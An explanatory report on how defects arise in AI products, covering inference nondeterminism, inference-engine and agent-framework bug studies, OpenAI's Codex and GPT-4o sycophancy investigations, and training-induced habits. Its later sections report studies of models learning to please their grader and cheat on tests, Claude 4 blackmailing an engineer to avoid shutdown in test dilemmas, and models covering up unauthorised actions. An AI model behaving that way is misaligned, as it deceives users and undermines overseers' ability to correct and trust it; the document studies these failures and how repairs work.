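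Thinking Machines ruled out the cause many engineers had assumed for the varying order, which was that a chip does many additions at once and they finish unpredictably. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. The same is true of a language model's whole calculation, as long as the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

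A server processes requests from many users together because this is more efficient, and the set of requests changes. The software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests are in the set. When there are few, for instance, it may split one long sum between several of the chip's processing cores so that none of them is idle, then combine the partial sums. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. The reply doesn't include anything from other users' prompts.

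These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues the reply from different text.

To measure how much replies to the same prompt vary, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 replies gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

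The company then rewrote three kinds of operation so that they always add in the same order, however many requests there are. In one of them, the usual software might split 1,000 items into four groups of 250 because four groups suit the chip at that moment. The new version always uses groups of 256, leaving 232 for the last group. With these changes, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Repeatability made the service slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard version of vLLM produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so repeatability probably doesn't have to slow the service this much.

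Variation between correct answers, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", is not itself a defect, but it makes defects harder to find. An engineer who sees a prompt fail once and then succeed may attribute the failure to chance. Anthropic's top-k fault would have looked like a chance failure because it appeared only at certain batch sizes. Engineers would benefit from a repeatable mode when they investigate complaints, even if their company decides that repeatable output is too slow for its customers.

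Small numerical differences can also damage training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a training program adjusts the model according to their scores. The software that runs the model and the software that trains it may round differently, so the training program uses slightly wrong probabilities for the model's text. In an experiment with maths problems, Thinking Machines found that scores collapsed partway through training when the team ignored this difference. Training went smoothly when the team either corrected for the difference or made the two programs agree exactly.

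### 929 bugs in five inference engines

An inference engine is the program that runs a model inside a serving system. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 929 bug reports from five of these engines: Llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The researchers randomly sampled resolved reports filed up to December 1, 2024, discarded those that weren't real bugs in the engine, and sorted the rest by hand.

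| Symptom | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% | vLLM stopped when requests asked for output in a fixed format |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% | DeepSpeed repeated the letter "e" |
| Feature failure | 107 | 11% | TensorRT-LLM produced an incomplete model file under one compression setting |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 6% | DeepSpeed generated text more slowly than expected |
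| Hang | 35 | 4% | MLC-LLM stopped responding while it processed a prompt |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% | Llama.cpp converted a broken model file without a warning |

A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the numbers add up to 932. The last row doesn't show how common silent errors are as Gu and colleagues define them. Liu and colleagues use the term only for hidden faults, such as a damaged file that looks complete, and count wrong answers as unexpected output.

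The share of bugs that produce wrong output also depends on when they appear. Of the bugs that appeared while people were installing an engine, 97 percent caused a crash. Of the 664 that appeared while the engine was running a model, 121, or 18 percent, produced unexpected output. The true share is probably higher, because the study relies on reports from users. A crash is obvious, but few users will notice that a model has become slightly worse at arithmetic, and fewer still will trace the problem to the engine.

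Liu and colleagues sorted the causes into five groups. Faults in the engine's own functions, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm, made up 41 percent. Incompatible hardware or software made up 29 percent and configuration 23 percent, while input and output handling and the management of memory and other resources made up 4 percent each. Functional faults matter most for wrong answers because they account for 88 of the 145 causes that the researchers linked to unexpected output. Incompatibility accounts for only 15, although it caused nearly as many crashes as functional faults did. In one functional fault, vLLM miscalculated the positions of words in the text, and its output differed from the original model's.

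The researchers also asked how a tester could recognise wrong output without knowing the right answer. In the 102 bugs where the text itself was wrong, they found five signs: garbled characters (36 percent), meaningless text (20 percent), results that varied with all randomness switched off (17 percent), abnormal length (15 percent) and repetition (13 percent). When they looked for these signs and for crashes in a small test of Llama.cpp, they found two new bugs, which the developers fixed.

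Such checks need no specification, and a search for garbled or foreign characters would probably have caught Anthropic's Thai greeting. They wouldn't have caught Gemma's $100 bill, which was fluent, of normal length and in plain English. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), another analysis of Transformers and vLLM found that existing tests missed most bugs, often because the test cases were inadequate.

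Gu and colleagues studied only faults that lower the quality of answers without reporting an error. They found 90 in vLLM and another engine, SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at about 44 percent, was text that looked fine but scored lower on standard tests. Rounding problems caused about 19 percent of the faults, even though the program's logic was correct. Numerical mistakes of every kind made up less than 2 percent of the causes in the 929-bug study, but crashes dominate that collection, and rounding seldom causes a crash.

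Testers can often check for this kind of defect more reliably than they can check the model itself. An inference engine is supposed to compute what the model's designers specified, and there is usually a slower, simpler program that already does so. In about half of the 70 cases, developers had compared the faulty engine with another one. Gu and colleagues automated the comparison in a tool, also called EKKA, which uses a language model to match the parts of the two programs and then compares their intermediate results.

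Two correct programs will still differ slightly because of rounding, so the tool calculates an error ratio for each part:

error ratio = ‖X<sub>T</sub> − Y<sub>R</sub>‖ / (‖X<sub>R</sub> − Y<sub>R</sub>‖ + ε)

Here X<sub>T</sub> is the suspect engine's result and X<sub>R</sub> is the trusted program's, both in low precision. Y<sub>R</sub> is the trusted program's result in full precision, the double bars denote the overall size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator therefore measures the error from rounding alone. A ratio near 1 suggests harmless rounding. If the ratio jumps at one part of the model and stays high afterwards, that part is probably defective.

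On a set of real silent errors, EKKA identified the cause at the first attempt 80 percent of the time, at an average cost of about $30 each. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the engines' developers confirmed. It is designed for faults in the model's code and in the low-level routines that run on the chip, which together cause about half of all silent errors. Before it can help, someone has to suspect a fault and supply prompts that show it, and at Anthropic that step took weeks.

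### The Codex investigation

Complaints about quality don't always lead to a large bug. In autumn 2025, a growing number of users wrote that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had become worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15. OpenAI saw no sign of a decline in its main product figures or in its own staff's use, but assigned a team of engineers to investigate full time. On October 31, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

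The engineers moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as outside customers and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. They improved the feedback command so they could trace a bad conversation to the specific hardware that had run it, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also tested each kind of hardware separately and built statistical models of what made users stay or leave. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it.

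Another bug was in constrained sampling, which restricts a model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one case, an English explanation of some code continued in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Claude users had seen almost the same symptom two months earlier for a different reason, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

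Other findings concerned how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that work quality falls with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions relied on summaries. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time. Many users could therefore have been getting worse results even though the service had hardly changed.

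The team also ruled out several possible causes. It reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model and found only two extra line breaks around the tool description, which did not affect performance. It also found no regression from two months of prompt changes or from the web search feature. These findings come from OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic's experience shows that a company's evaluations can miss a real decline. Still, the investigation went well beyond the usual evaluations, and its conclusion that several small causes had combined is plausible.

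It did miss at least one regression. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user's account, traces the regression to version 0.43.0 of the Codex program, released on October 1, 2025. As a security measure, that version deleted certain settings from the user's environment before the main program started. Some scientific software needs those settings to find its fast mathematical libraries. Without them, the software switched to much slower libraries without warning. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71, and he reports that some work on graphics chips ran 100 or more times slower.

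Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, shipped it in version 0.80.0 and thanked him in the release notes. The bug made tools run slowly for people with particular setups, but nothing in his account shows that the model's answers became worse for everyone else. He therefore goes too far in presenting it as the answer that OpenAI's investigators had failed to find. The bug may have contributed to a pattern Tibo describes, in which the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits, but neither account establishes that.

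OpenAI had tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, and the scores did not decline. The deletion affected only computers that relied on the missing settings, so an evaluation on any other computer would have passed.

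## How does training put unwanted behaviour into a release?

A model can learn bad habits in training, so it may return bad replies even when the serving system runs it exactly as specified. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases. An update in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter users, and from November 2025 the company's models mentioned goblins more and more often.

### How rewards shape replies

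OpenAI's post-training has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The ratings come from reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's Model Spec and popular with users. The signals and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

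The invented figures below illustrate how changing the weights can produce a habit. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two replies, one candid and one flattering.

| Reply | Main reward | User-feedback reward | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

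Training makes candid replies more likely at 20 percent and flattering replies more likely at 50 percent, with the change at 37.5 percent. Nobody has asked for flattery, and each signal may measure exactly what its designers wanted.

A defect such as flattery has no faulty line of code. The program that adds up the scores works correctly even when the model learns to flatter. The flattery is spread across the numbers that training adjusts, which also shape the model's other replies, so a programmer can't just delete it. Engineers have to examine what went into training, such as the rewards and example replies, and compare what the model writes at different stages.

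### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI's engineers often prepared an update by testing many small training changes separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

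One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of each change, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

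In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of its training. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, took OpenAI's longer account to mean that the company had never used the data this way before. This surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI's two statements leave it unclear how new this use of the data was.

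OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. It made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update was defective by the company's own written standard.

Before the launch, some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model at length said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured sycophancy either. The offline evaluations, run before customers saw the model, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide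 whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, since testers often have vague doubts about a new model, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them, so the flattery that made the model defective would also help it do well in the test. The testers' impressions didn't depend on users' approval, so they deserved more weight than their vagueness suggested.

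By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but left the model unchanged. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements unrelated to flattery.

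### Goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did far less harm, but OpenAI traced its cause in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. A single use could be charming, and the increase didn't look especially alarming at the time.

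With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase. OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities for ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy conversations produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives:

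- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

The average Nerdy response therefore held about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

The prompt alone could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful words. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex to compare replies the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. If the words had no effect on the scores, this would have happened in roughly half. The figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference can matter when training applies it repeatedly.

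OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose in Nerdy replies during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt, where they were much less common. Training had changed a single set of numbers that the model uses in every conversation, and nothing confined the change to replies with the Nerdy prompt.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI reuses some of the replies that its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those replies mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar habits, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

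OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention creatures to the Codex prompt. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI could change the prompt much faster than the model.

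### Equal scores, different behaviour

A word search can count mentions of goblins once somebody thinks to look for them, but an ordinary evaluation won't reveal such a habit if it doesn't affect the score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. The score can't distinguish these models, so arbitrary details of training decide which one the developers get.

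One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

Early case numbers determine only this difference. Suppose infections are growing at 0.1, or about 10 percent, a day. A β of 1.1 with a D of 1 day fits the data, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 days. In a city of a million people, the first pair leads to a peak of about 4,300 people infected at once, and the second to about 300,000. Fitting the early data better can't settle which forecast is right, so the forecaster needs other information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

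The same thing happens in large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same program, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Standard test scores were almost useless for predicting which classifiers would do best on the pixelated images, so picking the one with the highest standard score wouldn't have helped.

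Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so training favoured models that used them. Correcting the data addresses that fault. With underspecification, some of the possible models behave well, but the training process does not favour them over the others.

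Their language experiments found similar variation in 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that judged how alike two sentences were. The versions' agreement with human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how closely each version's association of jobs with men or women followed US employment statistics, and this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that trained one version and checked only its agreement with human ratings wouldn't know how strongly its product relied on gender.

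These models are tiny by current standards. Training one of today's largest models 50 times would be far too expensive for most purposes, so more recent evidence comes from other kinds of experiment.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

Suppose the grader, the automated process that scores replies in training, rewards honesty. A model that follows its developers' intentions will answer honestly, and so will a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave alike, and the developers can't distinguish them by their training scores or by an ordinary test.

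*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers used training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to want.

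The table shows how often each of two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Copy told that the grader rewards completion | Copy told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Across 14 coding evaluations on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more on some evaluations than on others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little.

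Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

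The two checkpoints came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that concentrated on capabilities and had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. The study also mostly covers coding, where training pressure is strong and the signs of grading are easy to recognise. Within those limits, it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue approval, in addition to teaching it particular habits. GPT-4o's flattery is weaker evidence of this, because a model can learn that agreeable replies earn rewards without representing a grader.

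The finding also casts doubt on the usual way of correcting a bad habit, which is to add training cases where the habit leads to a low score. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new cases too, so the training has nothing to correct.

### How far a repair carries over

Filtering the training data, as OpenAI did with the creature words, often works surprisingly poorly, though it seems like the closest equivalent to deleting a faulty line of code. This finding comes from *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of three unwanted traits in Gemini: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model, the older model that had written the example replies. For some small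 sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed both traits, but leaving the prompts out of the training did not. The researchers still don't know exactly which examples, or which features of them, pass on the traits.

A distinctive word should be easier to filter than a tendency to blackmail, though a filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed "raccoon" and "pigeon". OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained entirely after the fix.

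Rewards may not be the main source of such traits in every model. Another team report from Google DeepMind attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they don't extend the claim to other companies' models.

Anthropic has tested repairs for a more serious failure. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly attribute this to a gap in training rather than a reward for bad behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools.

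The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. They then tried examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

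| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked about as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios like the test. It also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass the test. The results depended heavily on the quality of the replies. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

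Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on cases that resemble the test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the test dilemmas. The two models had different training, so this isn't underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' strict sense, but the practical problem is the same. Training Sonnet 4.5 on similar cases also made the test less useful for finding any remaining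 faults.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further evidence that repairs can work outside the setting they were developed in. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

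Anthropic's summary of this work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), says the repairs did not degrade the models' other abilities, while the paper says they "largely" preserved them. The paper's title also contains an important restriction that the summary's title omits. All ten failures were well characterised, with public benchmarks that the agents could use to measure progress. Sycophancy now has such benchmarks, but nobody had one for goblins before a researcher happened to notice them.

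Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, is less optimistic about training in practice, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that narrow training had narrow effects. They showed that better training can carry over to several tests, but Lindsey judges that it often doesn't carry over far enough. Claude models have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, which supports Lindsey's more cautious view.

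Lindsey's team now spends more of its effort tracing the causes of such behaviour inside the model. Højmark and colleagues could often read a model's choice in its written reasoning, but that evidence is becoming less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

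## How do these defects compare with ordinary bugs in number, diagnosis and repair?

Most of the bugs that people report in AI products have causes familiar from ordinary software, unlike ChatGPT's goblins, which did not come from a faulty line of code. Four recent studies make it possible to estimate how many. In each, researchers read hundreds or thousands of public bug reports or fixes and sorted them by cause.

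### Four counts of reported bugs

Two of the studies cover agent frameworks, which are ready-made code for building agents. Xue, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 1,577 code changes that developers had accepted as bug fixes in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, and identified 1,026 bugs (*A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, 2025). Zhang, Zhang and Tan examined 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks, collected up to August 2025 (*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, 2026).

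The other two studies cover software that is closer to a finished product. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues labelled 1,268 posts and pieces of code from people building their own agents. Most came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Dai and colleagues sorted 3,864 bugs that users had reported in the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google).

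| Sample | Bugs | Largest conventional causes | Share tied to the model or its prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agent frameworks | 1,026 | Faulty code logic, 38%; misuse of programming interfaces, 25% | The study has no such category |
| Five agent frameworks | 409 | General programming mistakes, 51.8% | 21.5% |
| Agents built by developers | 1,268 | Faulty logic, 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub | 15.8% on Stack Overflow, 8.4% on GitHub |
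| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | 3,864 | Integration and configuration errors, 37.3% | 10.0% |

The figures in the last column depend on how each study defined its categories, and most of them shrink when the categories are examined closely. The 21.5 percent from the five frameworks covers 88 bugs. In 25 of them, the framework had sent a request that a particular model or its service didn't accept. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, responded only to the last of several system messages, so developers merged the messages into one. The same problem occurs whenever two programs expect different formats. Another 16 bugs were mistakes in coordinating agents, such as a workflow manager that mishandled loops and stopped too early. The share falls to 6.6 percent if only the 19 model replies that a framework couldn't process and the eight faulty prompts are counted as specific to language models.

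The figures from Islam and colleagues combine faulty prompts, replies in a format the code couldn't read, and "model bugs". They define a model bug as asking a model to do something it can't, such as asking a chat model to draw a picture. That is a developer's poor choice of component, not a flaw in the model. The 10 percent for the coding agents likewise includes 80 cases in which the product incorrectly determined which models or subscription features were available. Without those cases, the share is 7.9 percent.

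Xue and colleagues could not have found a cause specific to models, because all nine of their categories describe conventional mistakes, from faulty logic to typing errors. Zhang, Zhang and Tan counted mismatches between frameworks and models separately from general interface misuse, which partly explains why they found so many more. But Xue and colleagues did find a symptom they consider characteristic of this software. In 16.5 percent of the bugs, the program produced unexpected output with no obvious malfunction to explain it.

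Roughly 7 to 22 percent of the reported bugs are specific to language models, depending on the sample and the definition. Chen and colleagues collected 255 agent bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of reply, which made up 8.4 percent of the reports they read.

### What the counts leave out

These percentages cover only bugs that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Zhang, Dai and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their low figure for model behaviour, since developers tend to report failures that stop their work but tolerate or correct poor answers. They also counted a wrong answer as a bug only if it recurred when users gave instructions with the same meaning. Zhang, Zhang and Tan excluded fabricated answers because they were studying the framework, not the model. The model may therefore be at fault in more than one in ten bad experiences with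 a coding agent.

Public bug reports are especially likely to miss silent failures. Crashes and error messages accounted for 54 percent of the reported bugs in the five frameworks, and crashes for 61 percent of those on Stack Overflow. By contrast, *LogicHunter* (2026) describes a testing tool that searches for bugs directly, using an AI agent as its test oracle. The tool found 40 previously unknown bugs in three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. Ordinary test generators found none of the 40 with their usual oracles, though they are mainly designed to build regression tests. Forty bugs from one tool can't establish the true proportion, but they suggest that public reports badly understate silent failures. The silent bugs may still have conventional causes.

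Public repositories also contain very little about training or large-scale serving. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported a bug in the reward for the Nerdy personality, and Anthropic's routing of requests isn't in a public repository. The 929 reports on inference engines partly fill this gap, but they don't cover the private systems that companies build around those engines.

An older study shows that a sample of this kind can miss many training problems. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) examined 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, then interviewed 20 people who had built deep learning systems. The interviews produced four times as many examples of training problems as the public items. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the public items, while wrong labels came up 12 times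 in the interviews and once in the public items. Humbatova and colleagues had expected this, because asking a question online or opening a bug report doesn't usually solve a training problem.

### The case that most of these defects are ordinary

One could reasonably argue that most defects in AI products are ordinary programming mistakes with new symptoms. Before building their taxonomy of deep learning faults, Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 random fixes and bug reports from projects that used deep learning, and 97 concerned generic programming bugs. They had to filter their sample to find enough faults specific to deep learning.

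Misuse of programming interfaces seems to cause about the same share of bugs in agents as in other software. Islam and colleagues found that it caused 14.5 percent of agent bugs on Stack Overflow and 11.6 percent on GitHub. Earlier studies they cite found 17 percent in open-source C programs and 10 percent in compilers for deep learning. Data in the wrong format, however, accounted for only 2.2 percent of agent bugs, compared with 25 percent in an earlier study of deep-learning systems, probably because people who build agents use models that somebody else has trained.

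The argument that these defects are ordinary bugs is strongest for output handling. In one case collected by Chen and colleagues, Gemini CLI's model wrote a description of a code change that contained backticks, a punctuation mark that programmers often put around names. The application code passed the description to the computer's command line, which treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them from the text. The fault was in the application code. A person could have typed the same description, and programmers have known for decades that they must protect such text before passing it on. Most of the 100 applications that Shao and colleagues studied were missing input checks, an equally familiar defect.

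Serving faults also support the argument. The three that affected Claude in August 2025 could all have occurred in conventional software.

Some prompt-related failures are caused by ordinary bugs, and others by the wording of the prompt. Claude Code's caching bug was an ordinary logic error, and xAI blames a code update for Grok's posts of July 2025. But the sentence that limited the length of Claude Code's replies was not a programming error, and the application code delivered it correctly. Such a sentence is easy to remove, though conventional debugging offers no way to trace the failure back to it.

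The argument fails for trained behaviour such as GPT-4o's flattery, and partly for prompt injection, which also depends on what the model has learned. Choosing the wrong reward is an ordinary design mistake, but correcting the reward doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the wrong one.

The sceptic is probably right that most reported bugs have ordinary causes, but "only the symptom is new" understates the difference. An ordinary mistake can become very hard to find when its symptom is a fluent and plausible answer.

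### Diagnosis

To diagnose an ordinary bug, a programmer usually starts with an input that fails, runs the program again and traces the wrong value back to its source. Each step is harder when that value depends on a model's reply.

A failure may be hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues found that the bugs in their collection could depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files and one particular sequence of replies. In one report, Codex had edited several files when the conversation became too long, so the application code condensed it into a short summary that left out the edits. Codex then made a new plan, as if it had only just started, and waited for the user. No error appeared, and the user could discover the problem only by comparing the chat with the files. To reproduce the failure, a developer would have needed a similar conversation and a summary with the same omission.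 Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to tell users how to record and share the context of a failure.

A recording of the model's replies is most useful for defects in output handling. If a developer has saved the reply that caused a crash, they can feed it to the application code again without running the model, which makes the bug as repeatable as any other. Replaying a saved reply doesn't work for a defect in the prompt or the training, because the developer needs to know how often the model produces faulty replies.

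The symptom can also be a poor guide to the cause, because it depends on how the surrounding code reacts. Chen and colleagues compared what happened when a model passed unexpected values to a tool:

- LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases.
- Gemini CLI got stuck retrying in 13 of 29 cases.
- CrewAI, another framework, displayed an error message in five of seven cases.

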